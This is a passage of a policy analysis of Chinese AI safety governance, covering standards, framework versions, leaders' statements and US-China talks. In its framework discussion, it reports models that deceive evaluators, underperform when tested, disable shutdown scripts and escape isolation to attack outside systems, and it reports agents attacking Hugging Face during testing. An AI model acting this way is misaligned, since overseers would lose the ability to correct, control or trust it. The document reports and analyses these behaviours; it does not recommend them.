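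The comparison to a Stag Hunt assumes that neither country can build superintelligence alone, just as a lone hunter cannot catch the stag. Hawks fear superintelligence because one country might well build it alone. Graylin concedes that the military side of the rivalry is closer to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation depends on each government being able to see whether the other has cheated. He believes that the two countries can observe each other well enough, while McGuire thinks that no limit on AI could be verified today. Better methods of detecting secret training runs would do more to settle that disagreement than modeling the rivalry as a different game.

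### Is American conduct any safer?

Hawks usually assume that an American victory would be the safer result. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the crucial moment and use the time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if Washington would choose to use its lead that way. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. It promised "global AI dominance" and in 2025 targeted a group for dismissal that included most federal employees working on AI.

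Recent accidents also make it hard to treat the American record as a model. Loke recalls that when OpenAI's system attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in July 2026, the defenders turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Zhipu, after an American model refused to help them. She takes this as a sign that the two countries' interests in AI are not simply opposed. But the episode is weak evidence of how carefully Zhipu tests its models, and a model that helps defenders because it refuses fewer requests may help attackers too. Triolo himself acknowledges that some of the Chinese models of 2024 and 2025 lacked guardrails against helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. American carelessness is a good reason to doubt that an American lead would keep the world safe, but China could be careless too.

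Chinese officials make the same comparison. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American laboratories to slow development. The Trump administration refused, arguing that China would not slow down, and Beijing also rejected a coordinated slowdown. Around the same time, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay that discussed some of AI's existential risks and indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy.

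Kendra Schaefer, who leads research on technology policy at Trivium China, thinks foreigners misread such responses as indifference. She argues that China takes AI risk seriously and plans a good deal of regulation, but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Her account is less reassuring than Ó hÉigeartaigh's. He and Loke see a "strong appetite" in China for cooperation on risks, while Schaefer expects the two governments' different starting points to hinder their new dialogue. If she is right, Beijing will keep writing rules about how people use AI but will not give up capability to make the world safer, though that kind of restraint would most impress a sceptic.

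Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. But judging by the government's response to COVID-19, she also thinks it would close itself off after such an incident and not share what had happened. That secrecy would badly damage Sheehan's proposal for safety in parallel, which depends on each country being able to see how the other handles its risks.

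## Does "AI safety" mean the same thing in Chinese policy as in the West?

Graylin and Triolo left the same conference with different views of what Chinese officials mean by safety. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, had argued a year earlier that foreigners were reading their own concerns into the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that official uses of the word were beginning to include catastrophic risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, went further, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us," a convergence that Colville called imagined.

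Sheehan claimed only that the meaning of the word was widening, while Clark claimed that the two countries feared the same things. Colville's evidence is mostly about what regulators already used the word for, so it counts more against Clark's claim.

### The standards of March 2025

Colville relies mainly on generative AI standards that the CAC released in March 2025, to take effect that November. They set out how companies should filter and label training data. They also cover red-teaming, which means questioning the finished model to see whether its answers are acceptable. Each company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly, that covers every type of content its service generates in every language it supports.

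Developers must guard against 31 risks, some of them familiar abroad. Violations of "core socialist values", the Party's term for its official ideology, come first. These violations include undermining national unity and social stability, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security.

These headings could cover ordinary crimes, so Colville looked at sample questions that went on sale in 2024 as a supplement to the standards, and that one of the main bodies behind the standards had helped to write. According to these samples, advocating human rights can threaten state power, and Taiwan's democratisation undermines national unity. Academic research or a public artwork can also, according to the samples, count as terrorism or extremism, and bad publicity abroad can be a national security risk. The samples lack the authority of the standards, but they are a better guide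 than the headings to what a tester might look for.

Colville then connected the standards to an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Singer had treated the pledge as evidence of agreement with Western developers. Ten of the 17 companies also contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Work on the standards had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew about them when they signed. Colville concluded that the companies probably understood "AI safety and security" in the pledge much as the standards do, with political security first.

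That inference is weaker than the rest of his case. A company that must meet a censorship standard has a reason to help write it, and could still mean something other than censorship when it promises to test for dangerous abilities. The overlap does show that the signatories work under a definition of *anquan* that they cannot ignore.

Even Concordia supports Colville on the standards themselves, concluding in *AI Safety in China #21* that they covered only current harms. The trend since then also fits his account. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 report by two research groups that found political requirements had become increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI.

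### Colville's test of three chatbots

Colville also asked three new models, in English, whether they could recommend any exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models were Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek's R1. Most Western readers would find the question innocent, but the sample questions treat Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity.

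The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named no programmes and replied that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 recommended some, but it also promoted government-sponsored initiatives and stressed the limits of "national unity and social harmony". Colville then gave Zhipu's model a sample question about democratisation in Taiwan, and it answered that no such process existed.

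A test of three models with one or two questions can show that a behaviour exists, and this one shows that political limits affect answers in English as well as Chinese. Colville reached the DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, an outside service, so the limits were probably in the model itself and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's app.

The test can't show how common such answers are or what caused them. The March standards had not yet taken effect, so the companies may have been following older censorship rules, or the models may have absorbed the official line from their training data. Colville tested no foreign models for comparison. In July 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten leading models, some from outside China. According to HRIC, the models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries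 and 14 per cent of those involving more permissive ones. Models can evidently become somewhat cautious about politics without an order from Beijing.

HRIC ran its own small test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model avoided questions about Xi, the Communist Party and the events of 4 June 1989, and suggested changing the subject, but gave a direct and detailed assessment of Trump. This is better evidence of deliberate political limits, though it comes from one model and a handful of questions.

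Neither test covers catastrophic risk. A model that will not discuss Uyghur culture might still readily help with a pathogen, or it might refuse. To show that political control crowds out other kinds of safety, a tester would have to ask the same models both political questions and dangerous ones. Remler found that DeepSeek's answers moved towards the Party line, while other companies' models for a time stopped refusing most harmful biology questions. That finding supports Colville's ranking of priorities better than Colville's own test does.

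### Three versions of the framework

Sheehan and Singer base their case on a different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The same regulator's standards committee, TC260, has issued a version every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The first version divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it. The later two versions add a third class, which the drafters call derivative risks, for indirect effects on society.

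Version 1.0 already covered catastrophic risks, warning that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in that version. Version 2.0 said that extremists might obtain the necessary knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. As a countermeasure, the drafters proposed that developers keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data.

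Filtering sensitive data out of training is a real technique, but it does not match the danger the framework describes, because a model that never saw weapons data in training can still find it in documents it retrieves. The framework is also voluntary, so each company decides for itself what counts as sensitive.

On loss of control, version 1.0 said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. It classed this as an ethical risk of applying AI. The 2025 text added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. The proposed countermeasures were for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and for operators to have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

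The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), deals with behaviour that researchers have already reported. It lists as an inherent fault that a model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed passage describes models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and attacked real outside systems to improve their test scores, which closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Western researchers who worry about losing control of AI cite the same evidence. The evidence also weakens the case for the off switch, the remedy of 2025, because a model may be able to disable it.

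The preface goes further than the reported incidents. The drafters write that AI already shows signs of accelerating through recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement AI systems make to themselves helps with the next. They call for vigilance in case the speed and direction of progress exceed human control. They also promise to "actively study" shared norms for catastrophic risks, but don't suggest any. The same passage makes innovation and development the first priority.

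The phrase "loss of control" needs as much care as *anquan*. In the weapons entry of version 2.0, it refers to knowledge of weapons getting out of control, not an AI system. Outlook India reports that the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents in a May 2026 policy, and required developers to be able to detect and block improper behaviour. That risk could include something as ordinary as an agent deleting the wrong files. A search for the phrase in Chinese documents will therefore return many more results than there are warnings about AI escaping human control.

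The framework has also become more specific about open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks. Its drafters warned that flaws in a base model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". But they proposed only that developers do more to assess how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, and it does not address criminal use. In version 3.0 the drafters acknowledge that users may remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy after release. They also criticise closed models, because outsiders cannot easily check how their safeguards work.

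The most detailed advice in version 3.0 is about agents. An appendix on managing their risks fills about nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, compared with about six on technical countermeasures to all the risks in the main list. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, compares the appendix to a personnel system. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves high-risk actions, and the operator withdraws the agent's credentials when the agent is taken out of service. An engineer could follow this advice, and it would also help if an agent became dangerous, though the drafters may have been thinking mainly about data leaks and fraud.

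### Carnegie's audience test

Sheehan and Singer asked whether the drafters wrote version 2.0 for foreigners or for Chinese officials and companies. A document meant mainly for foreigners would be above all diplomacy, while one meant for use at home would be more likely to reflect what Chinese experts thought and to show which standards would come next.

They found evidence for both views. According to version 2.0, the first version was meant to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments. China Daily (2024) reported that TC260 had already linked the first version to the initiative when presenting it. Both versions came with official English translations, and some passages call for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new threats. China's state press also presented the second version to English readers as a global document,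 for example in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025).

Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience for version 2.0 was domestic. TC260 released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, the week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China promoted a different initiative, on helping other countries adopt AI. The first version had already led to domestic standards, and ten days after releasing the second, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

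The record of follow-up is their best evidence, because it shows officials using the document. The release date is weaker evidence, since officials could choose a domestic event and still expect foreign governments to read the translation. Geopolitechs gives another reason to favour the domestic reading. The CAC had become cautious about issuing new laws, and the annual updates let it keep its influence over AI without them.

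Although the catalogue is meant for a domestic audience, that audience may not give every risk in it equal weight. One week after releasing version 2.0, TC260 published practical guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. The guidelines explain how to classify and grade incidents but, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, do not explicitly address frontier risks. The committee had just described the danger of an AI system escaping control, and an emergency guide is an obvious place to tell people how to respond. The omission suggests that the committee had not yet included the most serious risks from the catalogue in its working documents.

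### Does version 3.0 change the answer?

The clues Sheehan and Singer used still point mainly to a domestic audience. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) places in the eastern city of Jinan. The CAC guided the work and one of its technical centres took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews lists 26 institutes, universities and companies among the drafters. It also describes a five-level scale for grading risks and new rules for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision; these rules are of little use to foreign governments.

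However, the framework shows more signs of a foreign audience than before. It promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched two months earlier with 29 member countries. It classes export controls by "individual countries" as a safety risk, under supply chain security. Its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to take sides, OhmyNews reports. These passages are clearly part of China's argument with the United States.

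The Foreign Ministry also cited the new version the day after its release, when a journalist asked how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons, and what it thought of American calls to slow down. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to the framework as evidence that China takes AI's risks seriously, according to TMTPost's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险*. He did not mention biological weapons. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) noted that Xi was expected to visit Washington later that month. TC260 had published both earlier versions in the same month of earlier years, so the visit doesn't explain the release date, but it may have made the document more useful to diplomats.

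Carnegie's either-or question therefore fits version 3.0 less well than it fitted version 2.0, and is more useful when asked of each passage separately. The pages on agents, grading and sandboxes look like preparation for domestic standards. The principles on catastrophic risk and loss of control mention building international consensus, so they may be positions for future negotiations. The descriptions of deceptive models are harder to classify because a diplomat could quote them, but they are technical enough to be useful to Chinese testers and contain nothing that flatters China.

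The domestic reading is therefore strongest for agents, which are already causing trouble in China, and weaker for the scenarios that Yao and Xue have warned about. A standard requiring companies to test whether a model hides its abilities would also strengthen the domestic reading for those scenarios.

### Political control first, catastrophic risk added

Colville and the Carnegie researchers agree on more than the word "imagined" suggests. Colville supports dialogue on catastrophic risk. Sheehan and Singer also say political control comes first in China's binding rules. Neither side claims that Beijing has replaced its old meaning of *anquan*.

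The framework supports Sheehan's view that the term has widened. Its third version describes deception by models and attempts to avoid shutdown in terms that a Western safety researcher would accept. Colville wrote too early to take this into account. But the framework still covers illegal content that threatens ideological security, and cognitive warfare (the use of information to influence how a population thinks). Its section on risks from the use of AI opens with agents, robots and cyberattacks rather than political content, but that order is only a weak sign of priorities, as is the order of the 31 risks in the 2025 standards.

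The amount of detail is a better sign, and on this measure Colville is right about which kind of safety Chinese officials have worked out how to enforce. A regulator can check whether a company has 2,000 test questions and whether it updated them this month. The remedies for catastrophic risk that Sheehan and Singer quote from version 2.0 include no such numbers, and a company could claim to have followed most of them without changing much.

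People close to the policy debate describe a similar order of priorities. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 thought that misuse and loss of control had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, but that the leaders had not yet made up their minds. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found people in the industry still occupied mainly with American chip restrictions, model registration and content compliance. According to Outlook India, Concordia's Brian Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks, and that the difference lies in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

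OhmyNews suggests that Americans worry about technology escaping from human beings, while China worries about it escaping the order of the state and society. This contrast is too simple, since American researchers also study bias and job losses, and the Chinese framework refers to human survival. But it helps explain how Chinese officials can fear a rogue agent and a dissident chatbot for the same reason, since neither is under their control. Sheehan and Singer similarly write that AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control.

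Part of Colville's objection would remain even if China adopted every Western test for catastrophic risk. He cites the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who lists AI's power to help authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. On that view, some of what the CAC does in the name of *anquan* adds to the risk.

Sheehan's proposal for safety in parallel does not require Americans to settle that disagreement, because the two governments could exchange methods for a few named dangers and leave out political content. They would have to name those dangers precisely, because if they agreed only to share tests for "AI safety", a Chinese official could reasonably offer a set of test questions about Taiwan.

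## Are Chinese leaders' warnings sincere or diplomatic?

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would require talks about a few named dangers, and those talks are worth more if China's leaders mean what they say about the dangers. Leaders' statements are the weakest of the five grades of evidence because leaders give up so little by making them. The statements still matter because ministries take their direction from the leadership and both sides of the dispute quote them.

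### Four warnings and their audiences

Three of the most quoted statements are in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. A fourth comes from an essay that Bloomberg covered in *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, published in The Business Times.

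| Date | Speaker | Audience | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice-premier | World Economic Forum, Davos | "reckless competition among countries" will lead to a "gray rhino" |
| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | World AI Conference, Shanghai | a global framework "that has broad consensus as soon as possible" |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping, president | World AI Conference, Shanghai | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |
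| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Readers of a magazine run by the CAC | abuse of AI by adversaries could "directly threaten China's political security" |

A gray rhino is an obvious danger that people ignore. Ding, speaking in Davos the day after Trump's second inauguration, described the danger as countries racing each other, not machines escaping control. He said China was ready to help write rules under the United Nations. Li asked for coordination without naming a danger. Only Xi spoke directly about loss of control, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would remain "always under human control".

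Chen went into far more detail. He put political danger first, warning that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to spread rumours and divide society. He then turned to hacking, and Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as American models that create new risks. He also worried about foreign spies who collect data with AI, Chinese users who give sensitive information to foreign chatbots, and algorithms that select targets in war. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and faster work on AI laws.

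Schaefer, of Trivium China, thought the essay also addressed some existential risks. Bloomberg's summary includes none, and its reporters concluded that Chen saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological independence, foreign threats and rivalry.

### What MIRI's list leaves out

MIRI presents its three-page memo as evidence that Chinese officials and prominent figures want to coordinate on AI. Seven of its 12 entries record what the government said or signed. In one, from a 2023 UN Security Council briefing, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to press a stop button. The other five come from CnAISDA and individual scholars. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, told the Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term.

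The memo shows that Chinese officials have been asking for international rules for years, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would accept, because MIRI chose only encouraging passages. In the same July 2026 speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others", as Thorbecke reports. Washington justifies its export controls on national security grounds, so Xi was complaining about American policy. MIRI quotes only the speech's call for cooperation. It also omits the failed 2024 talks in Geneva and the many official statements that put development first.

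The memo lists both Zeng's fears and the government's as signals "from China", though the two are different. A list of warnings also doesn't show how often leaders talk about AI without mentioning danger.

All seven government entries in MIRI's selection were addressed at least partly to foreigners. They are speeches at Davos, the UN and an international conference in Shanghai, an understanding with President Biden, and diplomatic documents. The selection weakens MIRI's case because it leaves out Xi's April 2025 remarks to the Politburo, which were not addressed to foreigners.

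### Beijing's answer to calls for a slower pace

Two months after MIRI published its memo, Beijing had a chance to show how far it was willing to cooperate. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that AI's abilities were outpacing the safeguards and proposed that companies, the United States and other democracies coordinate their response. According to Mint, he had also backed limits on chip exports and measures to slow China enough to widen the American lead.

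A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, rejected that approach, saying that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make it harder for countries to cooperate on regulating AI. The Global Times called Amodei's plan to contain Chinese AI an "unrealistic delusion". Trivium China reports that an opinion article in China Daily dismissed his letter as a "self-serving bid for profit".

A sceptic can reasonably point out that in July Beijing called on the world to prevent loss of control over AI, and in September it dismissed the most prominent proposal to slow down. Schaefer sees no contradiction, because in Schaefer's view China takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

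The replies were mainly about who would gain from a slowdown. Guo and the Global Times objected to containment, and both the Global Times and China Daily questioned Amodei's motives. Even a Chinese leader terrified of losing control of AI would probably have rejected a plan meant to keep China behind, so the refusal is weak evidence of indifference to the risk.

In April 2026 Zeng told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to prevent a catastrophe. If he is right, keeping AI "always under human control", as Beijing puts it, would at some point mean not building certain systems. Schaefer's list of Chinese responses includes no counter-offer to slow down on equal terms, which is evidence of how literally Beijing takes that phrase. Either the leadership doesn't share Zeng's view, or it thinks keeping up with the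 United States is more important. Trump refused to slow down too, so the same inference applies to Washington.

State media had been friendlier to caution when a Chinese scientist urged it. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), headlined "Better slow than sorry", printed excerpts from Zeng's interview with a *People's Daily* commentator about why safety should be the top priority. The editors added that his views were not necessarily theirs. The contrast with September suggests that the objection was less to slowing down than to an American company proposing it on terms that favoured the United States.

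### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The official talks restarted at the summit in Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release so that hackers could not exploit it, and ChinaTalk credits the model with putting AI safety back on the agenda between the US and China. Trump later said that he and Xi had discussed "standard" safety guardrails (Gizmodo, *Trump says he discussed standard AI safety guardrails with Xi*). The two leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings had helped prepare for this by holding 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019.

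Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* treated the summit as an opportunity that both governments had taken. According to Fudan University's analysis, the summit's value lay in a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and in continued dialogue, not in any immediate breakthrough. McGuire had been much less hopeful beforehand, rating China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

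Hart, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), thought Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly to gather information about the United States. She proposed judging the new talks by whether China sent technical experts.

The next round, in September, did little to pass that test. Treasury Secretary Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry described this as the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. He Lifeng is China's lead trade negotiator, so economic officials led the talks on both sides. Thorbecke had warned against this, arguing that AI safety should be kept separate from economic competition so that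 neither side could use it as a bargaining chip.

On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi said beside him that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Both men may have described China's position correctly, because Beijing opposed a slowdown and also wanted human control.

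Roytburg saw Xi's remark as a way for Beijing to look like the responsible party, and noted that it echoed speeches at the Security Council the day before. The timing did help Xi look responsible, but he had not borrowed the phrase from those speeches, since his Global AI Governance Initiative had used almost the same words in 2023. Roytburg also reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, so Xi stood to gain from the goodwill.

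The two governments described the results in similar terms. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

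The channel could be useful even to a government that does not fear extinction. Researcher Christopher LaRoche gives the example of runaway AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, where neither government has a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion is not a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked how the two sides would define an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Asia Society says that leaders' endorsement alone produces "a channel rather than a process".

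Neither leader took up the more ambitious idea in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that the September dialogue should consider a slower pace for the most advanced models. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University explained that large steps were unlikely because both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as important to their rivalry, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together.

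Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, which would have been close to what Sheehan proposed. The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, and Xi repeated his call to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The American side reported more specific results. Bessent described an understanding on military operations, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, joking that super intelligence "may be too super", as KJZZ reported. Global Times, relaying the official Xinhua account, quoted Xi's general call and listed neither of the American claims among the results.

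Kyle Chan thought Trump's confidence that the United States was ahead made it easier for him to approve talks, but considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Over these months Trump had moved from leaving AI alone to supporting joint guardrails, while Xi had said nearly the same thing in July, September and November. Xi's consistency makes it unlikely that he was improvising to please his hosts, but it also means that each repetition adds little evidence.

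### Why the words settle so little

A statement is evidence of concern only to the extent that a worried leader would be more likely to make it than an unworried one. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader who fears losing control of AI would call for human control at 95 summits out of 100, and one who only wants to look responsible would do so at 85. An observer who initially thought the two kinds of leader equally likely should put the chance of real fear at about 53 per cent after hearing the call. A statement that almost any leader would make at a summit is therefore weak evidence of concern.

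Xi's phrase could express worry about AI. It also brings prestige, especially among the countries that joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, and supports the Chinese argument that a responsible partner should not face export controls. Critics described in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use talks as "performative cover" for complaints about those controls. The article concedes that they may be right, but adds that AI has advanced quickly since the Biden administration and that China has paid more attention to its risks.

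The motives can also be mixed. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that safety talks could become another way to hold back China's technology, according to Thorbecke. A government that believed this might join the talks mainly to protect itself and still worry about rogue AI. Samm Sacks of New America, in Marketplace's *Finding common ground in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* (2026), stresses that both countries are deeply vulnerable to catastrophic risks, loss of control and cyberattacks. This gives both governments a reason to be sincere, but it does not show that they are.

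Even an organisation as sympathetic as Concordia AI has found it hard to tell whether a warning is sincere or diplomatic. When China's arms control white paper warned about AI and dual-use chemicals, Concordia suggested that the drafters might only have wanted to draw attention to China's leading role in an international workshop on the subject.

### What leaders tell a domestic audience

Statements to a Chinese audience are harder to explain as diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer used the same reasoning when they asked whether TC260 wrote its framework for foreigners. The best example from the leaders themselves is the Politburo study session of April 2025. Its official summary lists almost the same safeguards that Xi listed in Shanghai 15 months later. He was telling foreigners what he had already told his most senior colleagues, which is good evidence that he did not invent that part of the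 speech for diplomatic effect. The Third Plenum's clause on overseeing AI *anquan*, also addressed to officials at home, supports the same conclusion.

Domestic coverage of the Shanghai speech is weaker evidence of sincerity, because prestige abroad can also be popular at home. A CCTV programme, which Fudan University summarised as CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), presented the speech as China's "propositions and solutions" for governing AI worldwide.

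Chen's essay is the clearest warning to a domestic audience. He wrote it for the regulator's magazine, made concrete proposals for other ministries and, according to Bloomberg, did not mention the American calls for a slowdown. But Chen is the security minister, so even with a domestic audience, his call for more monitoring and stronger reviews may be a request for more power. China Daily also reported the essay in English three days later, so Beijing evidently didn't mind foreigners reading it.

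Chen was concerned enough to list many threats, but most were threats to the Party and the state. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he also repeated the usual priorities, summarising Xi's policy as treating innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". Cyberattacks are the main overlap between his list and the frontier risks that worry Western researchers. His warning about hacking is probably sincere, because he had specific models in mind and feared for China's own infrastructure.

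There is less evidence of this kind for loss of control. Xi's plainest sentence about it came at an international conference, in the month China launched its new AI organisation. The summary of the 2025 Politburo session did not specify what kind of emergency it meant. A later summary that named loss of control would be better evidence of the leadership's concern than another call for human control at a summit.

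## Have China's rules and institutions been turned on catastrophic risk?

Regulators, standards committees and testing bodies are responsible for the safeguards that Xi called for in Shanghai. They have built a demanding system of AI rules since 2021, and officials now mention weapons and loss of control more often. But none of the binding rules that Concordia, the Carnegie researchers or Reuters describe requires developers to test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, or whether it might escape its operators' control. A mandatory standard for AI agents, which officials were still drafting in September 2026, may be the first to come close to requiring such tests.

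### How the binding rules work

Three sets of rules form the core of the system. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms set up a register where companies file details of their algorithms. The 2022 rules on deep synthesis require companies to label synthetic content conspicuously. The 2023 rules on generative AI extended filing and self-assessment to chatbots and similar services.

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public filters its training data and tests the finished model with a bank of questions. It then files a security assessment containing the results with the CAC. The questions follow the 2025 national content standards, whose 31 risks Concordia classes as current harms.

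These rules can keep a product off the market. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the generative AI rules. They released several major products after the rules took effect that August. Chinese developers were already behind OpenAI at the time. The delay is one of the clearest cases of the Chinese state accepting slower AI for the sake of *anquan*, though it was mostly concerned about political content.

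The regulation on AI companions had a similar effect. The CAC and four other agencies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it came into force on 15 July. FDD's *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or restructured their companion features in response. The paper urges Washington to follow Beijing's example, although FDD has also published testimony on winning an AI arms race against China.

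Officials softened the companion rules before issuing them. They narrowed the scope to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They also dropped a requirement for a human to take over the conversation in a crisis, such as when a user is thinking about suicide. Instead, they asked companies to intervene as necessary and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI concluded that the changes removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Officials had softened the generative AI rules in a similar way in 2023. A rule on frontier risk would probably meet the same resistance, especially if it required expensive tests.

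### What the rules miss

The filing system applies when a company offers a service to the public. That is early enough to catch forbidden content, which a chatbot can't spread before people can use it. But it can be too late to prevent loss of control, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before a check at public release would have taken place.

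China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. According to The Standard, it relies instead on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. The rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, but officials would need a reason to ask for them before a company files.

Another regulation applies earlier in a model's development. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which review AI projects before they go ahead. In principle, a committee could stop a dangerous training run. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that exception. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by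 experts.

Concordia AI thinks the effect of the measures will depend on details that officials have not yet settled. CAICT and another state standards institute plan to write supporting standards on how to assess risks and what skills reviewers need. A sceptic would point out that each institution runs its own review committee or hires an outside centre to do the reviews. CAICT has said it may open such a centre, so the same body could end up both writing the standards and selling the reviews. The regulation does at least bar a centre from carrying out both reviews of the same project.

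Legislators added a clause on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause created no new legal requirements. The May 2026 policy on AI agents goes further. It requires developers to get better at blocking improper behaviour and leaves the final decision with the user, but Reuters mentions no test that an agent must pass.

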